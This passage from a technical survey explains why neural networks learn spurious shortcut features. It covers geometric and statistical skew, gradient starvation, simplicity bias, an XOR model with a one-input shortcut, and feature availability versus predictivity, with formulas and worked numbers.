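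Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, show when the tails of the data cause this skew. They model the four groups as clouds of points with the same shape but different centres. If the clouds are Gaussian, larger samples contain more extreme points. The largest of 100 standard normal values is typically about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. The majority therefore extends closer to the boundary than the minority, and maximising the margin tilts the classifier towards the shortcut. If the difference in reach is large enough compared with the shortcut, the classifier converges to the one that would be ideal if there were no minority. If the clouds have hard edges, as in a uniform distribution, both groups reach the edge and the classifier converges to the core feature.

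Even Gaussian tails do not always cause the problem. If the minority's share of the data stays fixed, the difference in reach between the groups slowly shrinks as the dataset grows, so the paper's Gaussian example has the minority's share fall with dataset size. Chaudhuri and colleagues also plotted the main features of Waterbirds and found that they did not look uniform, which is consistent with their explanation but weak evidence for it.

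### Lines, tinted pets and public transport

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this directly by training a max-margin classifier on the health data to tell lower from higher levels of obesity, using 20 features of a person's body and habits. In the original data, using public transport was almost unrelated to the label, and the classifier got every test case right. They then selected training examples so that this feature agreed with the label in 581 cases and disagreed in 10. A classifier trained on these examples was right on 99.5% of test cases where the feature agreed with the label, but only 57.2% of those where it disagreed.

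In one experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers drew coloured lines through the pictures, using a different pattern for each of the ten classes. Half of the training pictures had the pattern of their own class, and the other half had one of the remaining nine. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10% when the correlation between pattern and class was absent at test time.

Their task of telling cats from dogs has no visible shortcut. They tinted almost all of the 18,000 training photographs blue and about 20 of them green, regardless of the animal, so colour did not predict the label. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 20% on test photographs that were all tinted green. They propose that the ResNet used the difference between the colour channels. A blue-tinted picture has 95% of the original brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green one, while a green-tinted picture has the reverse.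 Adding the channels always recovers the original picture, but subtracting green from blue gives a positive copy of a blue-tinted picture and a negative copy of a green-tinted one. A classifier that uses this difference is right on nearly all the training pictures and can memorise the rest. The fall in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were tinted green.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute both image results to geometric skew, but their argument for these networks is informal. They acknowledge that statistical skew is also likely to affect a network trained by gradient descent.

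### Statistical skew

Repeating an example leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged but increases that example's influence on the gradient. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so a step moves the weights along the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The core feature contributes 1 to this average. If the majority makes up a fraction p of the examples and the shortcut has magnitude B, the shortcut contributes pB from the majority and −(1 − p)B from the minority, or (2p − 1)B in total. With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the shortcut weight therefore starts at 0.8 times the core weight, although it should end at zero.

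For the four-point dataset with B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of training exactly. They use the exponential loss exp(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, and infinitely small steps from zero. After training for a time t, the margins are

majority: ln(1 + 2pt),

minority: ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The core weight is half the sum of the two margins and the shortcut weight is half their difference. For p = 0.9, this gives:

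| Time t | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut / core | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.0097 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.000001 |

The shortcut weight rises to ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.10, and stays there. At that value, each minority example pulls the weight down nine times as hard as each majority example pulls it up, but there are nine times as many majority examples, so the pulls cancel. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth slows as the loss shrinks. The core weight grows roughly as ln t, so halving the ratio requires squaring the training time.

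Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for any easy task without geometric skew, the ratio of the shortcut's output to the core feature's output decays as 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues had already established this logarithmic rate, but did not show how the decay depends on p. In the new upper bound, 1/ln t is multiplied by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5, 2.2 for p = 0.9 and 4.6 for p = 0.99.

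The slow decay also depends on step size. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove that for linear models with exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate for vanishing gradients improves the rate from 1/log t to log(t)/√t.

A classifier can keep some weight on the shortcut and still make no mistakes. In the table, the core weight is always larger, so the classifier is right on all four points. At t = 100, it would fail only if the shortcut pointed the wrong way and was about four times as large as in training. With a larger B, the shortcut can outweigh the core feature at first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* describes such a start in a simple network, where the expected loss immediately falls on the majority and rises on the minority. But without geometric skew, and with small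 steps, the shortcut's contribution to the output never exceeds 1.10 when p is 0.9, whatever B is. The core feature eventually overtakes it, so lasting errors on ordinary minority examples must have an additional cause.

### Duplicating the majority ten to one

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to enlarge the majority without adding new images. They made two copies of each of 30,000 handwritten digits and added a shortcut to every copy, in the form of an extra channel with its pixels either all on or all off. The shortcut agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images formed the control set. For the experimental set, they duplicated the images whose shortcut agreed with the label, the majority, until there were ten for every minority image, for a total of 330,000. Both sets contain the same distinct images, so their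 max-margin classifiers are identical.

They did the same with 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and the coloured lines. The control set paired every picture with each of the ten line patterns, and the experimental set added 405,000 duplicates of correctly matched pictures. The paper gives the ratio of correctly matched to mismatched pictures as 10 to 1, although these numbers work out to 82 to 9.

On both tasks, the network trained with duplicates was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut's size and in its correlation with the label. This is good evidence that the number of repetitions matters by itself, but it does not establish that the networks were slowly approaching a solution that ignores the shortcut, as the linear theory predicts. A nonlinear network can have many solutions, and the early training steps may also affect which one it approaches.

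Greater imbalance can even help a nonlinear network learn the core feature. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. They tested the networks on examples where the shortcut was always wrong, and counted a run as successful if it reached 100% accuracy at any point. For networks with two layers and two attention heads, the number of successful runs rose from 0 of 30 at p = 0.5 to 23 of 30 at p = 0.9. For the smallest one-layer network, the number of successful runs fell from 10 to 0.

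Chou and Hoang suggest that once the shortcut fits the majority, those examples produce almost no gradient and the minority can reorganise the network. In the smallest network with p = 0.9, the minority's gradient was 8.8 times as strong as the majority's, close to the factor of nine at which the two groups' effects cancel in the linear model. In the two-layer network, it was 16.8 times as strong on average. No linear classifier can compute whether a sum is odd, so the result does not contradict the linear theory. With p = 0.5, the shortcut carries no information, and the two-layer networks failed without forming a strong shortcut. The imbalance seems to have helped the networks learn a difficult rule, which is a different problem from ignoring a shortcut when the core feature is easy.

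### More than one mechanism

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, even on the simplest tasks. For linear models trained by gradient descent on easy tasks, they think geometric and statistical skew probably account for all failures, because their upper bounds rule out reliance on the shortcut when both are absent. A remedy for one skew may not affect the other. For example, they point out in slides about the paper that repeating minority examples addresses statistical skew but not geometric skew.

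Neural networks also appear to fail for reasons other than geometric and statistical skews. In the CIFAR-10 duplication experiment, even the control network, whose data had neither skew, was not completely robust to changes in the lines. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors, and classifiers still did worse outside the training distribution. The people who label the groups may also miss some correlations. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the group labels in standard benchmark datasets do not fully capture the spurious correlations in them.

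## How a feature learned early holds back the others

The linear models of the previous section put some weight on the core feature from the first training step. But a neural network often has to build the core feature by combining several inputs, which takes time. If it learns a shortcut sooner, it may fit most of its training data before it has made much progress on the core feature, leaving little gradient for learning the rest of that feature.

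### How the gradient shrinks

With the logistic loss, an example with margin m changes the weights by an amount proportional to

1/(1 + exp(m)).

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.1 at 2.2 and 0.007 at 5. Suppose p = 0.9 and a network has so far learned only the shortcut. Its average loss is lowest when majority examples have a margin of log(p/(1 − p)), or 2.2, and minority examples have a margin of −2.2. The factor is then 0.1 for majority examples and 0.9 for minority examples, and multiplying each by the group's share of the data gives 0.09 for both groups. The two groups' pulls on the shortcut's weight cancel, as in the previous section, but their pulls on the core feature add up to 0.18, compared with 0.5 before training.

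Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general rule that once part of a network has become the best predictor that uses only the shortcut, the gradient towards the core feature is 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 36% at p = 0.9, 19% at 0.95 and 4% at 0.99. With no minority examples, the margins can keep growing and the remaining gradient shrinks towards zero.

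*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The paper considered one feature present in every example of a class and another present in only some. Once the network detects the common feature, it learns the rarer one more slowly.

### Simple features and complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure how strongly networks prefer simple features. They define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature. A linear feature, with one class on each side of zero, needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate over five intervals, so the boundary needs four.

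Shah and colleagues' main dataset has one linear feature and 49 independent, more complex 5-slab features, each of which is enough to determine the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which removed those features' relation to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others left its predictions and confidence essentially unchanged. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a network of 2,000 hidden units. When they removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the complex features, so neither the architecture nor the amount of data had prevented the networks from learning them.

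The same pattern appeared in images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images by the digit and made no measurable use of the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these experiments the simple feature was always right, so a network that used it had no errors left to correct. Shah and colleagues therefore tested a less reliable simple feature. They made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of the examples, which limits its accuracy to 95%, and combined it with 7-slab features, each 100% accurate. The networks still relied only on the linear feature, and their test accuracy was about 94% to 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the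 exceptions in a way that did not help on new examples. This looks like the memorisation described in earlier sections.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data have one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 noise coordinates. In the 3-slab coordinate, one class lies at 0 and the other at −1 and +1. If the second class is split evenly between −1 and +1, the coordinate has the same average in both classes, and the first gradient steps barely change its weights. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are at least about √d times as large as those on the 3-slab coordinate, and the network's outputs are close to +1 or −1. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which has no gradient for margins above 1, so little gradient remains for further learning.

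A network that used both coordinates would separate the classes by a larger margin in the input space. The preference for simple features therefore conflicts here with the preference for a large margin found in linear models. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such work has relied on partly artificial datasets because the field lacks a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They propose a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

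Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive feature later, when the simple one has left some examples misclassified. They add that the shortcut and the core feature in their task are both linear, so a preference for linear over nonlinear features cannot explain why a network would use one rather than the other.

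### Gradient starvation in very wide networks

Gradient starvation may explain how a feature learned early holds back the others. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrates it with two classes of points that form interlocking curves in the plane. If the curves overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If a small shift opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network separates them using the horizontal coordinate alone, and the boundary passes very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

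For their theory, they use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation for very wide networks. The weights of such a network change so little during training that its outputs are almost a linear function of them:

ŷ = Φθ.

Here θ is the change in the weights since the start of training, and each row of Φ contains the derivatives of the output on one training example. After multiplying each row by the example's label (the matrix Y does this), Pezeshki and colleagues split the result into three matrices by singular value decomposition:

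YΦ = U S Vᵀ.

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, the diagonal entry sⱼ of S is the strength of feature j, and Uᵢⱼ is how much feature j is present in example i. These features come from the decomposition and need not match anything a person would name, such as a bird or a background.

The network's response zⱼ measures how much it has learned of feature j. With a small penalty on the squared weight norm, of strength λ, training ends with approximately

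zⱼ = (sⱼ²/λ) · Σᵢ Uᵢⱼαᵢ,

where αᵢ is the factor 1/(1 + exp(m)) for example i. The same α's appear in the formula for every feature. If feature 1 becomes stronger, the margins of the examples that contain it rise and their α's fall, which lowers the response to any other feature that depends on those examples.

Pezeshki and colleagues define gradient starvation as a fall in the response to one feature when another becomes stronger. Their Theorem 2 proves that it occurs for two features that overlap slightly. If δ is the amount of overlap and s₁² is larger than s₂², then

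dz₂/ds₁² < 0.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be small. With δ = 0.1, λ = 1 and s₂² = 10, raising s₁² from 10 to 100 increases the response to feature 1 from 1.79 to 3.85, but lowers the response to feature 2 only from 1.46 to 1.41. The effect isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that if the strong feature is reliable wherever the model will be used, starvation may prevent overfitting by keeping the network from learning weaker features.

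Puli and colleagues' second objection is that the theorem's proof requires U to be close to the identity matrix, which implies that the training examples are nearly orthogonal. In their linear task, where the shortcut has scale B = 10, the dot product of two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value exceeds 101 about half the time. The squared length of an example is about 400, so these examples are far from orthogonal.

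The proof needs U to be close to the identity matrix, which means that each feature belongs almost entirely to one training example. But a shortcut is useful because most examples share it. In a set of 1,000 examples like Puli's, the shortcut's column of U would have 1,000 entries of about 0.03 in size, where the proof needs one entry near 1 and the rest near zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the features it is meant to explain. The mechanism may still operate on shortcuts, because gradients on well-fitted examples shrink whatever U looks like. But the theorem does not explain why spectral decoupling, a penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from their theory, succeeds in Puli's task.

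### An exclusive-or with a one-input shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network without the NTK approximation and follows its training well beyond the early stage. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, so the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third input is the shortcut, which matches the label in a fraction p of the examples. The remaining inputs are random noise.

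Neither of the first two inputs gives any information about the label by itself, so the network has to learn the combination. It could compute the label exactly as

y = (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)/2,

which takes four rectified linear units (ReLUs), the standard hidden units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the average of a·max(0, w·x) over all its hidden units, where w contains a unit's input weights and a is its output weight. Training adjusts both layers by gradient descent with the logistic loss and draws new examples at every step, so the network can't fit the minority by memorising a fixed set of exceptions.

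For each unit, let v be the weight on the shortcut and u the length of the part of w that helps compute the XOR. At the start, w has length θ and points in a random direction, so v is typically about θ/√d in size, while a is +θ or −θ. The learning rate is η. The analysis divides training into three phases.

The first phase aligns the sign of v with that of a. A unit with a positive a raises the output, so it helps predict the label from the shortcut only if v is positive too. In about half of the units, v starts with the wrong sign. Because v is small and each step moves it by about ηθ in the right direction, the signs match in every unit after roughly √(log d/d)/η steps.

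In the second phase, which takes about log log d/η steps, the shortcut grows exponentially. Apart from constant factors, each step increases |v| by

η(|v| + θ),

while the increase in u is at most about

η(u + θ(log d)ᶜ/√d),

where C is a constant. Both weights grow by compounding, but the second term is smaller for u by a factor of about √d, apart from powers of log d. This gives the shortcut a large head start. The shortcut correlates with the label on its own, whereas the gradient towards the XOR is roughly proportional to how much of it the unit already computes. By the end of this phase the network's prediction follows the shortcut on almost every input, although nothing has yet suppressed the growth of u.

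Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of the training time. Majority examples now have margins of about γ and minority examples about −γ, where γ is the average of v² over the units. The change in v at each step is about

ηv(p − 1/(1 + exp(−γ))),

so the shortcut grows more and more slowly as γ rises. The increase in u is at most about η·exp(−γ)·v²·u, using the largest v² of any unit, plus a very small term. As γ rises, exp(−γ) falls much faster than v² grows, and the core feature almost stops developing.

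### What Theorem 3.2 guarantees

Theorem 3.2 states the result of the three phases. With probability at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on the majority group and at most d⁻ᶜ on the minority group, so the two accuracies approach 100% and zero as d grows. The guarantee holds after about log d/η steps if the starting weights shrink like a power of 1/d, and slightly earlier if they shrink only like a power of 1/log d. The proof builds on an earlier analysis by Margalit Glasgow, which showed that a similar network learns the XOR in about log d/η steps when there is no shortcut.

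The theorem also requires the minority share, 1 − p, to vanish faster than 1/log d as d grows, though only the analysis of the third phase needs this condition. Minority examples have large negative margins, so their gradients do not shrink. If they made up a fixed share of the data, their combined gradient would eventually outweigh the majority's and the shortcut's weight would stop growing. During the third phase, γ rises to about log log d, where exp(−γ) is about 1/log d, and the minority share must stay below that. The condition is mild in that 1/log d falls very slowly and is still about 7% when d is a million, but it excludes any minority share that stays constant as d grows.

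The result answers part of Puli and colleagues' first objection. Long after the early stage, the network still fails to learn the XOR, during a period in which it could have learned it if the shortcut had been absent. According to the proof, this happens because the gradient shrinks. But the theorem covers a limited number of steps, so the network may still learn the core feature afterwards. It also concerns a linear shortcut and a nonlinear core feature, so it cannot explain failures in Puli and colleagues' task, where both are linear.

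### When the minority share stays constant

LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the outcome changes when the minority share is constant. According to the formula for v, the shortcut stops growing when γ reaches log(p/(1 − p)), and its weight shrinks if γ exceeds that value. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the shortcut weights first rose and then fell when the minority was large enough. Several units began to learn the XOR around step 500. The units split into two groups, one for the XOR and one for the shortcut, and the shortcut weights never disappeared. In a similar simulation with 50 units, the network eventually classified both the majority and minority groups perfectly.

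They also calculate, for an idealised network with one hidden unit, how long the core feature takes to overtake the shortcut. Let g = log(p/(1 − p)), and let u₀ be the core weight when the shortcut has reached its equilibrium. The number of steps is about

log(√g/u₀) / (2p(1 − p)·g·η).

The term 2p(1 − p) is the remaining gradient from the start of this section. With u₀ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the formula gives:

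| Minority share | Gradient towards the core feature, relative to no correlation | Steps until the core feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | about 250 |
| 1% | 4% | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about 8,100 |

These figures are rough because the calculation ignores the effect of the growing core feature on the margins and puts both features in the same unit, whereas different units learned them in the simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full proof as an open problem. If the pattern holds, Puli and colleagues are right that early preference alone is not enough to explain a permanent failure. With a constant minority share and an unlimited supply of new examples, the shortcut delays learning of the core feature but does not prevent it.

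### Complexity and correlation strength

Qiu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of features. Most of their experiments use parities. A parity is the product of a chosen set of inputs, each +1 or −1, and its degree is the number of inputs in the set. An exclusive-or is a parity of degree 2, up to its sign, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's shortcut is a parity of degree 1. Gradient descent takes much longer to learn parities of higher degree, so Qiu and colleagues could vary the complexity of the core feature and the shortcut separately by choosing the degree of each.

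They calculate the gradients at the start of training for a network with one hidden layer. For a shortcut of degree s and a core feature of degree c, the ratio between the gradients on their inputs is of the order of

(2p − 1)·n^((c − s)/2),

where n is the number of inputs. The first factor is the strength of the correlation and the second is the difference in complexity. For small n the exact formula gives a smaller ratio than this approximation suggests. With 21 inputs, p = 0.9, a shortcut of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10, the shortcut's gradient is about 16 times as large.

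In experiments with a network of 100 hidden units and new examples at every step, simpler shortcuts delayed the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Training time changed little as p rose to about 0.8, then increased sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut's gradient may begin to exceed the core feature's at this threshold. For degrees 4 and 10, however, the two initial gradients are already equal at p ≈ 0.52. The factor 4p(1 − p) may be enough to explain the pattern, since dividing by it multiplies the training time by only 1.6 at p = 0.8, but by 2.8 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.99.

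Even at p = 0.99, their network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. Unlike Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers, it learned fastest when there was no correlation.

A network can also make progress on the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues observed this with "staircase" functions, which take the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where learning the short terms helps with the longer ones. This affects methods that stop training early and treat the misclassified examples as the minority group. These methods correctly identified most of the minority group in the parity task but not in the staircase task.

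As in the XOR simulations, separate groups of hidden units learned the two features, and the shortcut remained after the network had learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues checked this by refitting only the last layer on balanced data to see whether it could recover the shortcut. It could when p was high, even in networks trained with regularisation, but when p was about 0.6 the network gradually lost this information. Their loss formula suggests why. At p = 0.9, the best contribution from the shortcut is 2.20 when the network has learned nothing about the core feature, and it falls only to 1.10 as the core feature's contribution grows, the same limit as in the linear model of the previous section.

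The delay is more likely to become a lasting failure when the training set is finite. Qiu and colleagues repeated the parity experiments with fixed sets of 20,000 and 40,000 examples, and many runs with a strong correlation ended with the network making little use of the core feature. A likely reason is that the network can memorise the minority examples before it has learned the core feature. Their gradients then shrink as well, leaving almost nothing to drive further learning.

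## What makes one feature easier to use than another

The shortcuts in earlier sections had larger values than the core feature or were simpler to compute. Either property can lead a network to use a feature more than its accuracy justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call a feature's ease of use its availability. They distinguish this from its predictivity, how often the feature alone gives the right label, and built datasets that let them set the two separately.

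### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Each example starts as two numbers, z_core and z_shortcut. In class +1, they come from normal distributions with means μ_core and μ_shortcut and a standard deviation of 1. In class −1, the means have the opposite sign. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. In the main experiments, the core feature is 90% predictive and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

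The network receives a vector of 100 coordinates instead of these two numbers:

x = α_core·z_core·w_core + α_shortcut·z_shortcut·w_shortcut.

Each w is a random direction of length 1, and each α is an amplification factor. A large α can represent a feature with large values or one that appears in many places at once. Hermann and colleagues also vary availability by "nesting", which passes a feature through one or more random layers that the network has to undo. Neither amplification nor nesting affects how well the underlying number predicts the label.

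The best possible classifier for these data may use both features, so some reliance on the shortcut is correct. To measure the excess, the researchers test a trained network on 900 combinations of z_core and z_shortcut, spread evenly over a grid. If the network's answer ŷ is +1 or −1, its reliance on the shortcut amounts to

|average of ŷ·sign(z_shortcut)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_core)|.

A network's reliance on the shortcut is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

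### When availability outweighs predictivity

The main network had eight ReLU layers and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features were 90% predictive, it favoured the more amplified one. It also had a shortcut bias when the shortcut was only 85% predictive but amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity.

In that second case, the optimal classifier gives z_shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of z_core. It is right 90.7% of the time, so the shortcut adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of the core feature alone. The optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network's bias has to exceed 0.67 before the shortcut outweighs the core feature. The paper gives an exact bias, 0.53, for only one example network. A network with a positive bias therefore overuses the shortcut, but the shortcut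 may not determine most of its answers.

Deeper networks had a larger bias when trained on the same data. Networks with ReLU or tanh units also had a larger bias than a network with linear units when the features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, whereas linear models were nearly unbiased. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. The networks favoured the shortcut when both features had the same scale but the core feature was more deeply nested.

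### Object size and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a square and a circle. The square's colour depended on z_core and the circle's on z_shortcut. When both were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area increased, up to five times its original size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does.

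They also trained a ResNet-18 on 1,200 Waterbirds pictures, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier that used both features. They found the same pattern in CelebA, where the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive and the shortcut was smiling.

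Hermann and colleagues infer that the backgrounds are more available than the birds. On its own, this inference is nearly circular, because they attribute to availability whatever predictivity does not explain. Their experiments on altered pictures are better evidence. Accuracy on mismatched pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. Filtering fine detail out of the background or adding noise to it also made networks rely more on the bird. However, some of these changes may make it harder to tell land from water, which would reduce the background's predictivity as well as its availability.

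### What the kernel theorems prove

To explain why nonlinear networks behave differently, Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation for very wide networks. The kernel's eigenfunctions are output patterns that the network learns independently of one another, at speeds given by their eigenvalues. On the two-feature data, a two-layer network with linear units has one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, a weighted sum of the features. With ReLU units, it has two: the same weighted sum and a curved function.

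The sensitivity ζ to a feature measures how much the learned function changes when that feature is rescaled. It is based on the normalised dot product of the functions before and after rescaling, which is 1 if they differ only by a positive constant factor. ζ is a derivative of this dot product with respect to the feature's scale, taken at the lowest order where the two features give different values.

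For the linear network, rescaling a feature only multiplies the whole function by a constant, which the normalisation removes. Every derivative is zero, so Hermann and colleagues call the network unbiased. For the ReLU network, rescaling changes the mixture of the two eigenfunctions. The derivatives for the two features are equal up to the eighth order and first differ at the ninth:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670·(α₁α₂μ₁μ₂)⁸·(α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂²)/(α₁²μ₁² + α₂²μ₂²)⁹.

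All the other factors are positive, so the sign depends only on α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂². By this rule, the network favours the feature with the larger product of amplification and mean. If the features are equally predictive, the network favours the more amplified one. If the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the network favours the shortcut once its amplification is more than about 1.24 (1.28/1.04) times that of the core feature.

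The proof replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. To check this, Hermann and colleagues fitted both kernels to 50 examples and found the same pattern of results. A more serious limitation is the proof's assumption that each class varies very little around its mean. As this variation shrinks to zero, both features become perfectly predictive, and μ becomes a second scale factor instead of a measure of predictivity. The 50-example check does not address this, because it used a standard deviation of 0.01 and means of at least 0.1, so the classes barely overlapped.

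A difference at the ninth derivative is also extremely small. If one feature grows by 10%, the ninth-order terms for the two features differ by at most about 10⁻¹⁴. Expanding the alignment formula gives a larger eighth-order term that has the opposite sign and is the same for both features. As a result, slightly enlarging the feature with the larger product changes the alignment less than enlarging the other one, while slightly shrinking it changes the alignment more. The rule agrees with the direction of the experimental results but cannot explain their size.

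### Why linear models can be unbiased or strongly biased

The finding that linear models are nearly unbiased is compatible with the result in the section on scale because the two results concern different kinds of data. In that section, a linear max-margin classifier strongly favoured a shortcut with large values, as in Puli and colleagues' theorem.

In Hermann's experiments with amplification, the classes overlap and the inputs vary in only two directions, so no linear model can classify every example correctly. If we fit a logistic regression without penalising large weights, scaling up the weights eventually raises the loss, because the model becomes more confident in its mistakes. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights. With predictivities of 85% and 90% and a large sample, these are about 0.84 on z_shortcut and 2.06 on z_core. If we multiply the shortcut's values by 64, dividing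 its weight by 64, to about 0.013, gives the same output for every example. The possible predictions and their losses are the same as before, so the best predictions do not change. The same argument applies to the squared-error loss that Hermann and colleagues used.

When the training data are separable, the loss has no finite minimum, and gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier. Rescaling a feature can change this classifier's predictions. In the section on scale, noise dimensions let a shortcut feature with a large scale dominate, even though some training examples contradicted it.

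Scale can also affect a linear model on overlapping classes if training stops early. Gradient descent fits a feature at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its scale, so amplifying the shortcut by a factor of 64 makes it about 4,000 times faster to fit. This could explain a small remaining bias in the linear models.

The theorem on linear networks does not explain the experimental result, because "unbiased" has a different meaning in the theorem. With almost no variation within the classes, the linear network's weights are proportional to α·μ, so each feature's contribution to the output grows with α². If the amplification ratio is 64, nearly all of the output comes from the shortcut. This network is still unbiased in the theorem's sense, because rescaling a feature does not change the alignment measure.

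A ReLU network can also compensate for a change in a feature's scale by adjusting its first-layer weights, so it can still represent the same functions. However, its loss usually has many minima. The starting weights and the path of training determine which minimum it reaches, and both can favour the feature with the larger scale.

### Choosing between equally predictive cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made every cue equally predictive. They trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation all changed together, so any one of them was enough to identify the three classes. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another, and each network's answer showed which cue it used.

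Researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three relied on colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour defined the right answer. When any other cue defined it, the fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance, or one in three. The ResNet made some use of the other cues, most of all size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour, the networks relied most on size.

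On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but the differences were smaller. No cue fully explained their predictions, which suggests they also used something the researchers had not labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ResNet's order of preference among cues to the cues' complexity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a cue, is uncomputable, so they instead looked for the smallest version of the ResNet that could fit each cue with less than 1% training error. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order of preference. Scimeca and colleagues argue that a larger share of all possible weight settings computes simple functions, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

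They tested this by taking networks that relied on a known cue, randomly changing their weights and retraining them on the original mixture of cues. The larger the change a network could undergo without switching cues, the more of the weight space that cue's solutions presumably occupy. Colour ranked first and orientation last, but shape ranked above size, whereas the ResNet preferred size to shape. This is only partial support, since the test had just four cues. The parameter counts are not fully independent evidence, because the smallest network that can learn a cue depends on both the cue's complexity and how well training works.

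Researchers have not agreed on a general measure of availability. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several candidates, including the number of pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs, and how easily a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. Availability may also depend on the architecture. In Paren's experiments with noisy parities, transformers handled noisy features better, and fully connected networks learned complex ones better when they had more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different regularisation and learning rates, so the architecture may not be the only cause of these differences.

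### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

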